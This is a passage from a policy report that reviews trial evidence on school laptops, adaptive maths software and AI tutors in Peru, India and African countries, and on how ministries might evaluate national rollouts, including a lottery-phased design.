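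The main result is a gain of 0.44 SD in maths, but it leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test. Four of those were due to get an assistant but had already dropped out of the programme for lack of devices or internet. With every school that sat the final test included, the gain is 0.33 SD. The lower figure is the better guide for a ministry, since some of its schools will drop out too. The trial has other limits. About 45 per cent of enrolled pupils did not sit the final test, one of the researchers works for Khan Academy, and boarding schools have their pupils all day, which is probably why two-fifths of the extra practice took place outside school hours. Even if the true effect were half that size, it would still be a large gain from adding a part-time assistant to software the schools already had.

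### Andhra Pradesh's state-run programme

All the gains described so far came from programmes that researchers or outside funders helped to run. The worry is that such gains will disappear when a government is in charge, as a charity's did in the Kenyan contract-teacher trial when the ministry ran the programme. The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh offers a better test because its government started its own programme in 2019 and pays for it. Each school in the programme gets 30 tablets with adaptive maths software from an Indian company, ConveGenius, and has to set up a lab for grades 6 to 9. *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito, 2025), a trial registration, describes the plan for 520 schools, in which maths teachers would use the lab for two of their eight weekly periods.

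A team led by Michael Kremer compared 60 schools that had personalised adaptive learning software with 60 that did not. *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (2026), a brochure from PAL Works, a group that promotes this kind of software, reports the result for 14,000 pupils. In 17 months, pupils with the software gained 0.74 SD and the others gained 0.31 SD, a difference of 0.43 SD. According to UChicago (2025), the gain equals nearly two extra years of school. Kremer presented the findings in Delhi in September 2025, at a session that ConveGenius helped to organise. The programme now covers 1,224 schools and about 325,000 pupils, who each use the software for 80 minutes a week.

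If this holds up, it is the most important result in the field for governments, because it is twice the Rajasthan gain and comes from a state's own programme. There are two reasons to expect the final figure to be lower. The researchers registered the trial only in January 2025, well over a year after it began, so outsiders cannot check the analysis against a plan fixed in advance. Pupils also took the final test on tablets, which those in the software schools had been using every week, so some of the difference could come from familiarity with the device. In March 2026 the researchers updated the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials. The entry now describes a follow-up in 80 of the schools that compares tests on paper and on tablets, apparently to check for this effect.

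The choice of schools may also have skewed the result. The team drew the 60 software schools from about 500 already in the programme, and a school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the software in the previous two years. If the draw favoured heavy users, the result is too high for the average school. The follow-up should help here too, because it looks at how scores vary with use across a wider set of schools.

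Andhra Pradesh's state-run programme depends on field staff whom the software company hires and manages. Each covers 10 to 15 schools, visiting them to fix problems and press teachers to hold the sessions. The researchers have randomly varied how often the staff visit, across 524 schools, to measure how much of the programme's use depends on the visits. Andhra Pradesh may therefore be better evidence that a government can buy a working programme than that its education department can run one alone.

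### Slow gains from internet, and none found in Uruguay

A defender of the Peruvian laptops could say that schools take years to learn how to use new technology. The best support for this also comes from Peru, where Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho studied primary schools as they got internet connections, using the same second-grade exams as the laptop trial. According to Cueto and colleagues' summary of the 2023 article, scores were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher one year after a school got a connection and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five years.

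The internet connections weren't assigned at random. The study compares how scores changed around the date when each school went online, so its estimate is right only if scores in those schools would otherwise have changed as much as scores in the others. Schools that get internet early may be improving for other reasons, such as a new road or a determined head teacher. But the gain is plausible, because a connection gives teachers new material every year, whereas the XO's 200 e-books stayed the same. The gain of 0.11 SD after five years is half of what Mindspark added in Rajasthan in 18 months. Internet at home doesn't seem to have the same effect. An experiment in Lima that gave primary pupils laptops with internet found no short-term gain in test scores.

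Laptops should have had their best chance in Uruguay, which was among the more capable states that bought the XO and whose programme, Plan Ceibal, reached children across the country. In 2020 the economist María Lucía Yanguas compared people who were at school when the laptops came with those who were slightly too old to get one. She found no effect on enrolling in or finishing secondary school, or on going to university. The only change, contrary to what advocates of school computers expect, was that those who did go to university were somewhat less likely to choose science and technology and more likely to choose social sciences.

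Yanguas measured how far pupils went in school, not how much they knew, so her study cannot rule out gains in maths or reading that did not affect how far they went. Still, it makes it hard to blame Peru's result on a weak state alone. Her separate study of Argentina, however, found that access to computers and internet improved promotion and graduation in secondary school. I would not put much weight on any one of these studies, because comparisons between age groups can also reflect other changes in the same years.

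### Why the laptops failed

The obvious explanations for Peru's result are too little time, poor implementation and the wrong product.

Peru's laptops are unlikely to have needed more years to raise exam results, which did not begin to improve in the eight years after the laptops arrived. Too few minutes of use a week does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Teachers in the Peruvian programme reported about 48 extra minutes of computer use a week, while in Uttar Pradesh the assistants added about 40 minutes and scores rose by a third of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough, because the Peruvian figure covers every subject and relies on teachers' memories, while the Indian one comes from logs of maths practice. But if minutes were all that mattered, Peru should have seen some improvement.

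The Peruvian government can fairly be blamed for poor implementation. It trained too few teachers, and the effects of the training did not last. No trial has tested whether better training would have made the programme work, because nobody randomly gave some XO schools strong support and others none. Oreopoulos and colleagues ran that experiment with Khan Academy, and support made an enormous difference there. But the assistants in Uttar Pradesh had a definite task, which was to get a class to open a set of maths exercises twice a week and finish them. An equally diligent assistant in a Peruvian village would have had a paint program, a calculator, a chat tool, Tetris, a music editor and some e-books, and would have had to invent the lesson.

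The wrong product seems to me the main reason the laptops did not raise learning in Peru. Nothing on the XO found out what a child did not understand, set a suitable question and corrected the answer. G in the formula was therefore close to zero, and better delivery, repair or training would have produced little gain. The tests of reasoning and vocabulary could have picked up learning of a broader kind, but they did not show it. One Laptop per Child's founders would have said that they meant children to learn by exploring, not by drilling arithmetic, which was a reasonable hope in 2005.

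Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh offered the same exercises before the assistants came, but most pupils never saw them. How much of a product's effect a school gets depends on implementation. In a low-capacity state that is usually the larger worry, because a ministry can buy better software in a few months but cannot quickly find people to run the sessions. Encouragingly, these people can have modest qualifications, as in Rajasthan, where the assistants had no training in maths or Hindi. A ministry that cannot produce thousands of better teachers might manage to hire thousands of reliable assistants and pay them on time, though in Kenya salaries were paid late.

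A ministry should therefore be careful about judging a programme by how long pupils use the device. Time on the device predicts learning when pupils spend it on something that teaches, as in Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh, where scores rose roughly in line with use. For the XO laptop, the same measure would have looked encouraging without indicating learning, because much of the extra use was play.

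Like any other software, an AI tutor needs electricity, a place in the timetable and an adult in the room. A frontier model can find a pupil's mistake and explain it, which nothing on the XO could do. But an ordinary chatbot responds only when asked, whereas Mindspark chooses the next question, and pupils who are four grades behind are the least likely to know what to ask. A ministry can require a version that tests pupils first and then leads them through exercises at their own level. It should also ask for a log that separates minutes spent on exercises from minutes spent on everything else.

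## What trials of AI tutors have found, and what changes at national scale

Researchers have tested AI tutors in schools in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana, and in each trial pupils with the tutor learned more than those without it. The XO laptop, by contrast, never raised test scores in Peru. But the AI tutor trials were small and depended on people and conditions that a national programme would not have.

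### Three trials in African schools

In June and July 2024 a World Bank team, with money from the Mastercard Foundation, ran an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). The team chose schools with computer labs and invited every first-year senior secondary pupil, most of them about 15. Around half signed up. A lottery gave places to 657, and the other 671 got nothing extra. Those with places could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prompt, written by the researchers, that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and then walked round the room keeping pupils on task. Pupils attended for about 13 hours on average.

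The winners scored 0.31 SD higher than the losers on a paper test afterwards. The overall score included questions about AI and computers, which gave an advantage to pupils who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. The most convincing result is a gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the topics of the sessions.

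The Nigerian result has some weak points. Only 64 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the losers took the final test, though the effect stayed positive when the team corrected for this. One large school, Idia College, had about a third of the pupils, and without it the overall gain falls to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The losers also got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours of English with a teacher present. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, members of the team admit that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone", but argue that after-school teaching in groups rarely achieves as much. The bank's reproducibility team reran the code and got the same results (San Martin and Sajid 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*), which rules out slips in the calculations but none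 of the other problems.

The trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra hours because the AI sessions replaced ordinary maths lessons. Google ran it with Fab AI, an education technology organisation, with funding from Google.org and the Gates Foundation. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks in late 2025. Pupils shared a device in pairs and used a setting called Guided Learning, in which Gemini mostly asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. These classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the 12 that Google had asked for.

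Oxford MeasurEd, a consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others (p = 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about three times in a hundred), but the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The 0.258 SD figure is adjusted for pupils' starting scores, which were a little lower in the Gemini classes. Such an adjustment is standard, but without it the gain is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant.

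Gains in Sierra Leone varied widely between pupils. Google estimates that a pupil who began one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below gained about 0.06. Eighth-graders gained 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders did 0.08 SD worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so a few teachers could account for that result. Eleven teachers told the researchers that pupils' poor reading and writing got in the way. But pupils who did poorly on Google's reading test gained about as much as stronger readers.

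Rising Academies, a network of schools, built a WhatsApp maths tutor called Rori and tried it in 11 of its schools in Ghana between February and August 2023. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to carry on as before. One of the researchers worked for the network. Pupils with Rori got a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, fewer than 30 hours in all. Rori is closer to Mindspark, the Indian maths and Hindi software, than to an ordinary chatbot, since it leads pupils through more than 500 short lessons and uses language models partly to interpret what they type. On a 35-question test, the Rori pupils improved by 5.1 questions and the others by 2.1, a difference of 0.36 SD.

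This is the largest of the three effects and the least reliable. Only 477 of the 637 pupils who took the first test took the second. The Rori schools lost about 30 per cent of their pupils and the other schools about 20 per cent. The pupils who dropped out had lower starting scores, and if they were also learning more slowly, losing more of them would make Rori look better than it was. The researchers also analysed the results as if a lottery had assigned each pupil separately, when it had assigned only 11 schools. One excellent head teacher among the five Rori schools could explain much of the gain, so the reported p-value (below 0.001) exaggerates how certain the result is.

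### When the chatbot just gives the answers

All three African trials used a tutor that somebody had set up to teach. A trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high-school maths classes also tested a chatbot without that setup. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions, and some with only a textbook. On a later unaided exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used the textbook, according to the website Live in the Future. They had copied answers far more often than pupils with the hint version. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the advantage of the hint version over the ordinary one at 0.18 SD. The Turkish programme lasted only four sessions, so it can't show whether pupils would have learned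 better habits with time.

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay about it. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, without AI both times. Most of them asked it for explanations. The few who had it write the essay kept no advantage, but students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may partly explain this. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary pupils in which using AI for homework lowered exam scores. The loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, and those who spent as long on it as pupils without AI did just as well in the exam.

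So the damage seems to come from skipping the work. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 causal studies, found much the same. Pupils did better work while they had AI, but the results were mixed once they had to manage without it, and tools with teaching guardrails looked more promising. By November 2026 there were 52 causal studies, which Stanford's AI Hub for Education still calls sparse (*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, 2026).

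A ministry can require a guarded tutor in lessons, as Google did in Sierra Leone by locking every pupil account to Guided Learning. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted answers made up a quarter of messages in the first week but only 5 per cent over the whole trial. Even with a good tutor at school, pupils with a phone can still get an ordinary chatbot to do their homework at home.

### What "two years of schooling" means

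The African results became widely known in another form. World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes the Nigerian gain as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, gives Google's result as 1.2 to 1.7 years in eight weeks. The conversion is a single division:

years of schooling = effect of the programme ÷ what a typical pupil gains in a year

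The World Bank's 0.31 SD equals two years of learning if a typical pupil gains about 0.155 SD a year. Google's range implies a yearly gain of 0.15 to 0.21 SD. These yearly gains are rough averages for poorer countries, where many pupils learn very little at school.

The number of years therefore depends as much on how much pupils normally learn as on how much the programme adds. In Port Loko, the scores of pupils in the ordinary classes rose by just 0.007 SD during the trial. If Google had used that rate, Gemini's gain of 0.258 SD would have equalled 37 trial periods, or about nine school years. In Rajasthan, pupils without Mindspark gained about 0.31 SD a year in maths, and at that rate 0.258 SD would equal ten months.

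The conversion also compares results from different tests. The yearly gain comes from other pupils taking other exams, while the tests in these trials gave more weight to what the programme had just taught. Pupils improve much faster on a topic they have studied in the last few weeks than across a whole subject. Nobody has yet checked whether the gains lasted.

A gain of 0.24 SD in English moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, a smaller change than the two grades that "two years" suggests. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full year of the programme could add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD, assuming every extra session helps as much as the earlier ones did. At the top of that range, an average pupil would score higher than 98 out of every 100 classmates, a far larger gain than any school programme mentioned so far has produced.

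A better comparison is with other programmes. De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median effect of randomised trials in poorer countries was 0.10 SD, and they place their own result above about 80 per cent of those trials. That ranking is impressive without the conversion, and a minister can understand it just as easily.

### What a ministry would lose

Effects are usually larger in trials than in the national programmes that follow, because pilots have better conditions. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials show fairly clearly which of those conditions would disappear at national scale.

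The biggest loss at national scale would probably be the support staff. In Sierra Leone, the charity EducAid kept a monitor at each of the 12 schools every day of the trial to charge tablets, help teachers and fix technical problems, according to the trial's registration by Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*. The monitors also logged cancelled lessons and passed urgent problems straight to the research team. Their help mattered because internet and power failures were the teachers' most common complaint about their schools' facilities. One teacher said that the connection normally dropped unless the monitor stepped in. El Salvador would need more than 5,000 monitors to put one in each public school, or perhaps 400 if each covered a dozen schools, as the software company's staff do in Andhra Pradesh.

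Without such people, pupils might hardly use the tutor. In Uttar Pradesh, pupils in schools without an assistant did only about a seventh as much Khan Academy practice as pupils in schools with one. Google estimates that each hour with Gemini produced a gain of 0.016 SD. If use in Port Loko had fallen in the same proportion, from 15 hours to about two, the gain would have been roughly 0.04 SD. This calculation is crude, since timetabled lessons would preserve some of the hours, but it shows how much the gain depends on someone keeping the sessions going.

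Ghahramani compares the 69 per cent of pupils who reached 12 hours in Sierra Leone with the five per cent typical of voluntary educational technology. The comparison is unfair to other products, because these pupils used Gemini in compulsory maths lessons. The 69 per cent mostly measures whether pupils came to school and whether teachers held the sessions. It is still encouraging, because teachers in many programmes leave the devices unused.

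A national programme would also have to include schools that the trials could leave out. The Nigerian schools already had computer labs. The Port Loko trial excluded classes with many pupils under 13 if the school had nowhere else to put those pupils. Rising Academies' schools were used to regular testing and observation. A ministry can buy tablets and routers for the schools that the researchers passed over, but it can't do much about a weak mobile signal. It would also have to teach less willing pupils, since those in the Benin City trial had volunteered and nearly half of those invited did not sign up.

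In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already doing well gained most, and in Nigeria so did pupils from better-off homes. A national programme has to reach the others too. On Google's estimates, the average gain would be about 0.15 SD instead of 0.25 SD in a district where pupils start half an SD behind those in Port Loko.

None of these trials lasted a full school year, so nobody knows yet what happens when the novelty wears off. Teachers in Sierra Leone described children rushing to class, and one had to ask pupils from other classes who wanted to join to be patient. Pupils there showed little sign of boredom over eight weeks. They started fewer conversations as the weeks went by, but these grew from about 10 messages each in the second week to 22 in the eighth. The Nigerian pupils kept gaining from each extra session.

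The longest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed 18 middle schools in the US state of Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their existing daily remedial maths sessions. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same as pupils in other studies gained from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. Pupils' messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

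In Tennessee, Khanmigo competed with daily remedial sessions, whereas in Port Loko, Gemini replaced lessons in which pupils were learning almost nothing, so the same tutor could well achieve more in Sierra Leone. Even so, the Tennessee result is the best available guide to how pupils use an AI tutor in its second year, after the initial attention has faded.

The choice of test matters too, though switching to a national exam would reduce measured gains more than real ones, because the exam covers the whole syllabus. Mindspark's large gains in Rajasthan did not show up in official exams. Students in the Nigerian trial did gain on their ordinary English exam, which is encouraging.

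Some of what made the pilots work would be easy to keep at national scale. Teachers in Sierra Leone got only one day of training, from trainers whom Google's partners had taught in the same way, and no coaching afterwards. Each lesson followed a fixed order, which a ministry can print and hand out. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs worked with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had found. Judging by the message counts, each pair sent a message about once every seven minutes, so they must have spent much of the lesson reading, talking and listening to the teacher.

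Keeping teachers in charge of the content is harder. Teachers in Port Loko wrote their own starting prompts for each lesson. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial with 7,200 students, suggests that this may matter a good deal. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised exams. Earlier studies had found harm from generic chatbots and centrally designed tools. University instructors have more time and training than most teachers in a low-capacity state, but the trial still gives reason to be wary of a single package designed in the capital.

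### Are AI tutors different from laptops?

Optimists argue that AI tutors differ from earlier school technology because they teach. Children given an XO laptop had to work out what to do with it, while a chatbot can explain a fraction four ways and ask a question to check whether the child understood. Unlike older adaptive software, it doesn't need a bank of thousands of questions. One teacher in Sierra Leone was surprised to find Gemini teaching the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language.

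*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, within a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, and the AI tutors needed only two simple prompts. But the study left out sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other tabs, so its results apply to students who are trying to learn. Models have also improved since the African trials, so a tutor using a current model would probably produce larger gains with the same pupils.

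Sceptics argue that many earlier products had equally promising results at this stage. Mindspark raised scores much faster in Delhi's after-school centres than in ordinary schools in Rajasthan. In Kenya, contract teachers raised scores when a charity ran the programme but had no measurable effect when the ministry ran it. De Simone and colleagues themselves note that effects usually shrink as programmes grow. Several trials of AI tutors have resembled the Delhi trial, but none has resembled the one in Rajasthan.

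Both views can be right, because the optimists are mostly talking about what the tutor can do and the sceptics about how much pupils will use it. The laptops did not teach effectively. AI tutors can, but pupils use them too little, which was also Khan Academy's problem in Uttar Pradesh before the assistants came. Pupils in Tennessee, for example, mostly did not use a capable tutor that was one click away. Low use is the easier problem, since a government can solve it with timetables and modestly paid staff, but better models will not solve it on their own.

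For planning purposes, a ministry might expect a gain of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 SD in the first year of a reasonably well-run programme. That range runs from the Tennessee result to about half the size of the African ones, but it is a guess, and a pessimist could defend an estimate of zero. A gain of 0.10 SD would match the median trial in poorer countries and would be well worth having if the programme were cheap. But it would move an average pupil only from the 50th percentile to the 54th, far short of what a minister who promised two years of schooling in six weeks would need to deliver.

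The estimate also assumes that the ministry copies the trials, with fixed lessons, a tutor with guardrails and a teacher in the room. Simply giving every pupil a login would be a different programme, and the closest evidence on that comes from the ordinary chatbot tested in Turkey.

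## Why rollouts outrun their evaluations

The evaluation gap is the difference between how widely schools use a product and how much is known about its effects. UNICEF's *Global Annual Results Report 2025* reports that programmes the agency supported had reached 126 million children through digital learning platforms by the end of 2025. Evidence on AI in schools is much thinner. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) report that a Stanford repository held 1,686 papers in June 2026, of which only 52, about 3 per cent, were strong causal studies. The repository had more than doubled in size since a review in March, but a ministry cannot learn from most of this research whether AI changed what pupils learned.

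### How the gap forms

Ministries count devices, accounts and users because those figures are available immediately, but the figures depend on how each is defined. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. *AI Leap*, Apolitical's case study of the Estonian programme, reports that in March 7,700 students had activated their accounts and just under half of those used the app each week. That is fewer than 3,900 students, or less than a fifth of the 20,000. Use may have grown by May, and neither figure measures learning, but Estonia deserves credit for publishing the smaller one.

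Many ministries lack the means to measure learning. The share of UNICEF-supported countries with an effective system for assessing pupils rose from 39 to 63 per cent over the agency's last planning period, which left more than a third without one.

Ministries also have to commit money before trials report. A trial of one school year needs perhaps three months to choose schools and test pupils, ten months of teaching, and five months to mark and analyse the final tests. The Sierra Leone trial of Google's Gemini took about five months for that last stage, finishing data collection on 10 December 2025 (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) and publishing its report in mid-May. Results therefore arrive about 18 months after a trial starts, and by then a ministry on an annual budget has had to ask for the second year's money and has probably spent some of it.

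Governments often give the product to the comparison schools too, as Peru did when an early study of its laptops ended. With AI the comparison can fail without any government decision, because pupils have phones. Most Estonian students were already using chatbots for schoolwork before the national programme began. If a share u of pupils use AI in the programme schools and a share v in the comparison schools, and use raises a pupil's score by E, the trial will measure

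(u − v) × E

If 80 per cent of pupils in the programme schools use an AI tutor, and using it raises their scores by 0.20 standard deviations (SD), the measured gain is 0.16 SD when nobody in the comparison schools uses AI. It falls to 0.10 SD if 30 per cent of comparison pupils use AI and benefit equally. Detecting the smaller gain takes about two and a half times as many schools. A ministry should still want to know the smaller gain, because its choice is between an official tutor and whatever pupils do on their own.

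Products also change while researchers study them. Curtiss Wyss and Olsen say UNESCO estimates that education technology products change every 18 months, but UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023), the summary of the report they cite, gives 36 months. The longer figure is less alarming because an 18-month trial would leave another 18 months to use the result, but it dates from before most schools had used chatbots.

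### What survives a change of model

Pupils in the Nigerian trial used a chatbot running on GPT-4 in mid-2024. When the World Bank published the results in 2025, OpenAI already had newer models on sale. If a vendor replaces its model every six months, the model tested in a one-year trial will be at least two versions old when the results are published.

Such a trial is still useful because it tests much besides the model. The OECD (2026) concludes from the research so far that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide it, and that without them pupils produce better work but learn no more. The Turkish trial, in which pupils did worse after using an ordinary chatbot, is consistent with this. These findings concern how the AI tutor behaves, and a ministry can require the same behaviour from next year's model.

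Findings about the conditions of use carry over to new software even better. In Uttar Pradesh, part-time assistants multiplied the amount pupils practised by getting them to log in, and pupils would still have needed the assistants with a new version of the software.

Researchers can also design a trial so that its result will last. QS's *Evidence, education, and EdTech* describes a randomised study that Eedi, a maths learning company, and Google DeepMind have begun with 1,525 students in ten British secondary schools. The study should show how much of an AI tutor's effect comes from its teaching method and how much from adapting to each pupil. That would help a ministry write a specification whichever company's model it buys.

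However, a model update may undo this design, so that a tutor that used to give hints starts giving answers. Estonia's programme guards against this by continuously testing its app against 19 criteria that educational psychologists drew up, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes and asks them to explain their reasoning. Checking a new model this way is far quicker than running a trial, so a ministry could use a trial to establish that a tutor with certain habits raises scores, then use the checklist to establish that the new version still has those habits. This approach depends on the 19 criteria capturing the habits that matter, which nobody has yet shown.

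The size of the effect is the evaluation finding least likely to hold for a newer model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the old result may be too low. But pupils may also rely more on a tutor that can do more of their work, and learn less, so a ministry shouldn't assume that the old figure is a minimum.

### The evidence panel's ranking

For governments that wait for evidence, the most useful summary is probably the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's *Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* (2023). The British and American aid agencies, the World Bank and UNICEF convened the 13-member panel, which the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the education professor Kwame Akyeampong co-chair. Its researchers searched more than 13,000 studies, and its ranking of approaches draws on about 550 evaluations.

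The panel sorted programmes by how much they improve learning for their cost and how strong the evidence is. The "Great Buys" include detailed lesson plans with materials and coaching for teachers, and teaching children by their level instead of their grade. Laptops, tablets and computers alone are a "Bad Buy", along with other inputs that schools receive without any change in teaching, such as textbooks and extra buildings. The panel calls buying hardware alone "almost always a bad use of funds", citing studies that found no effect in Peru and Colombia, and harm in Israel and Costa Rica.

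The panel rated software that adapts to each child's level higher, as "Promising but Limited Evidence", but only for schools that already have computers. Most of the good results came from programmes outside school hours, and a government-run programme in China had no effect on learning. The panel asked for large-scale trials, run with governments, of software that replaces ordinary lessons. The studies from Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh have since provided some, so a new edition might well raise the rating for adaptive software. Nothing published since 2023 gives a reason to change the rating for hardware.

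Only 120 of the 550 studies had data on costs, so the panel often had to judge value for money from the costs of similar programmes. It also ranked categories of programme, so a ministry that runs a Great Buy badly will still get a bad result.

Its rules for admitting studies required, among other things, that a randomised trial assign at least 20 schools or classes by lottery, have similar dropout in both groups, and account for how the lottery was done in its analysis. The Ghanaian trial of the WhatsApp tutor Rori would have failed all three requirements.

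### Who does the evaluating

Education technology companies know their products best but seldom test them rigorously. According to UNESCO, 7 per cent of those in the United Kingdom had run a randomised trial. In a survey in 17 American states, only 11 per cent of teachers and administrators had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. The education company Pearson funded its own studies to contest an independent analysis that found its products had no effect.

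Donors and development banks do not sell the technology, but they have an interest in defending their own projects. University researchers are more independent, though they need access that a ministry or company can refuse. There are also few of them, so a ministry looking for a second opinion may end up asking the same people. Karthik Muralidharan, who tested Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan, sits on the evidence panel, and Emily Cupito, who managed its research team, later registered the Andhra Pradesh trial. There is nothing improper in this, and the panel was cautious about software like Mindspark.

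### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI is building its own instrument. In OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the company describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. The suite works in five parts:

1. Written instructions set how ChatGPT should teach.
2. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text, pick out "learning moments" in pupils' conversations after the removal of identifying details.
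3. Graders score each moment for whether the pupil got where they wanted and whether the tutoring followed good teaching practice.
4. Other graders follow the same pupil over months, looking at persistence and planning, for example.
5. Pupils take standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, inside ChatGPT.

A ministry or school can add exam scores or classroom observations.

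The suite could show what an exam cannot, such as whether a pupil who asked for answers in September is working through problems by March. It would also be quick and could cover a whole country. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted at the launch that no long-term study had yet shown how generative AI affects learning, and the suite is at least meant to help fill that gap.

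It cannot show by itself what pupils would have learned without ChatGPT, because pupils who don't use it leave no conversations to grade. Pupils who give up on the tutor also disappear from the data. Persistence in a chat is a sign of learning only if it predicts what a pupil can do alone on paper. The Estonian study may help to establish whether it does.

OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models, which creates a deeper problem. If engineers adjust a model until the graders give it higher scores, the scores will rise whether or not pupils learn more, much as exam results rise when teachers drill the exam. A ministry can protect itself by keeping the exam papers and the choice of comparison schools out of the supplier's hands, and by writing its right to publish into the contract.

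In a trial by OpenAI, over 300 college students studied for two exams, some with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of giving them answers, and others with ordinary online resources. Study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15 per cent, but OpenAI detected no difference between the groups in neuroscience. *A consequential moment for AI and education*, a later OpenAI newsletter, calls the research on AI and learning "early and mixed".

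Estonia's programme covered all 154 upper secondary schools from the outset so that every student would have the same access. Researchers can still randomly assign different versions of the app or ways of using it, but unless they withhold the app from some students, they have no group without it for comparison. The trial's findings were due in 2026.

### UNICEF's evaluation in six countries

UNICEF has gone further than most agencies by hiring an outside evaluator for Blue Unicorn, a portfolio of seven learning products that it helps governments to adopt. The research organisation ICEI describes the evaluation in *Evaluating EdTech at Scale*. The first countries evaluated are Egypt, Ghana, Malaysia, Rwanda, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe. The sample for each product is about 600 children in the lower primary years, some in schools that use it and some in similar schools that don't. All of them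 take adapted versions of two widely used tests of early reading and maths.

The tests and the method are much the same everywhere, so ministries will be able to compare products, which company-run studies rarely allow. The researchers also record how much children use each product.

The design is weaker on cause and effect. *Addressing the Global Learning Crisis through Evaluation of Educational Technology*, a conference proposal on the study, reports that the researchers chose the schools deliberately and matched them instead of assigning them at random. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can see, such as size and location, but not for those they can't, such as a determined head teacher. The programme also lasts 12 weeks, with 40 to 60 hours of use per child, or three to five hours a week, as the suppliers recommend. Pupils in Uttar Pradesh managed only 47 minutes a week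 even with an assistant, so the study may show what a product does at a level of use that few ministries could sustain.

UNICEF's *Blue Unicorn Portfolio* reports that Bhutan's government is paying to extend Eduten, a Finnish maths product, nationwide to more than 34,000 learners. Matific, an Australian maths product, is moving into a larger phase in Honduras and Ukraine that could reach 800,000. The report gives no learning results beside these figures.

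### A rollout phased by lottery

Few countries can equip every school at once, and OpenAI describes national rollouts as typically phased. A ministry usually starts with well-connected schools or keen head teachers, as El Salvador did, and then cannot fairly compare them with the rest. If it chooses the order by lottery instead, the later schools become a control group at almost no extra cost.

Suppose that a ministry wants to put an AI tutor into 1,200 schools and can manage 400 a year.

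1. Officials list the schools that are ready, meaning that they have power, a connection and a head teacher who agrees to take part.
2. They group the schools by region and size, and draw lots within each group, in public, to form three waves.
3. Before anything starts, examiners test pupils in 100 schools from wave 1 and 100 from wave 3, picked at random.
4. Wave 1 begins. At the end of the year, the examiners return to the same 200 schools with a test on paper.
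5. Researchers compare the schools by the wave they drew, including any wave 1 school where the tutor never worked. Leaving out the failures would bring back the difference between well-run and badly run schools.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Tutor | Waiting | Waiting |
| Year 2 | Tutor | Tutor | Waiting |
| Year 3 | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |

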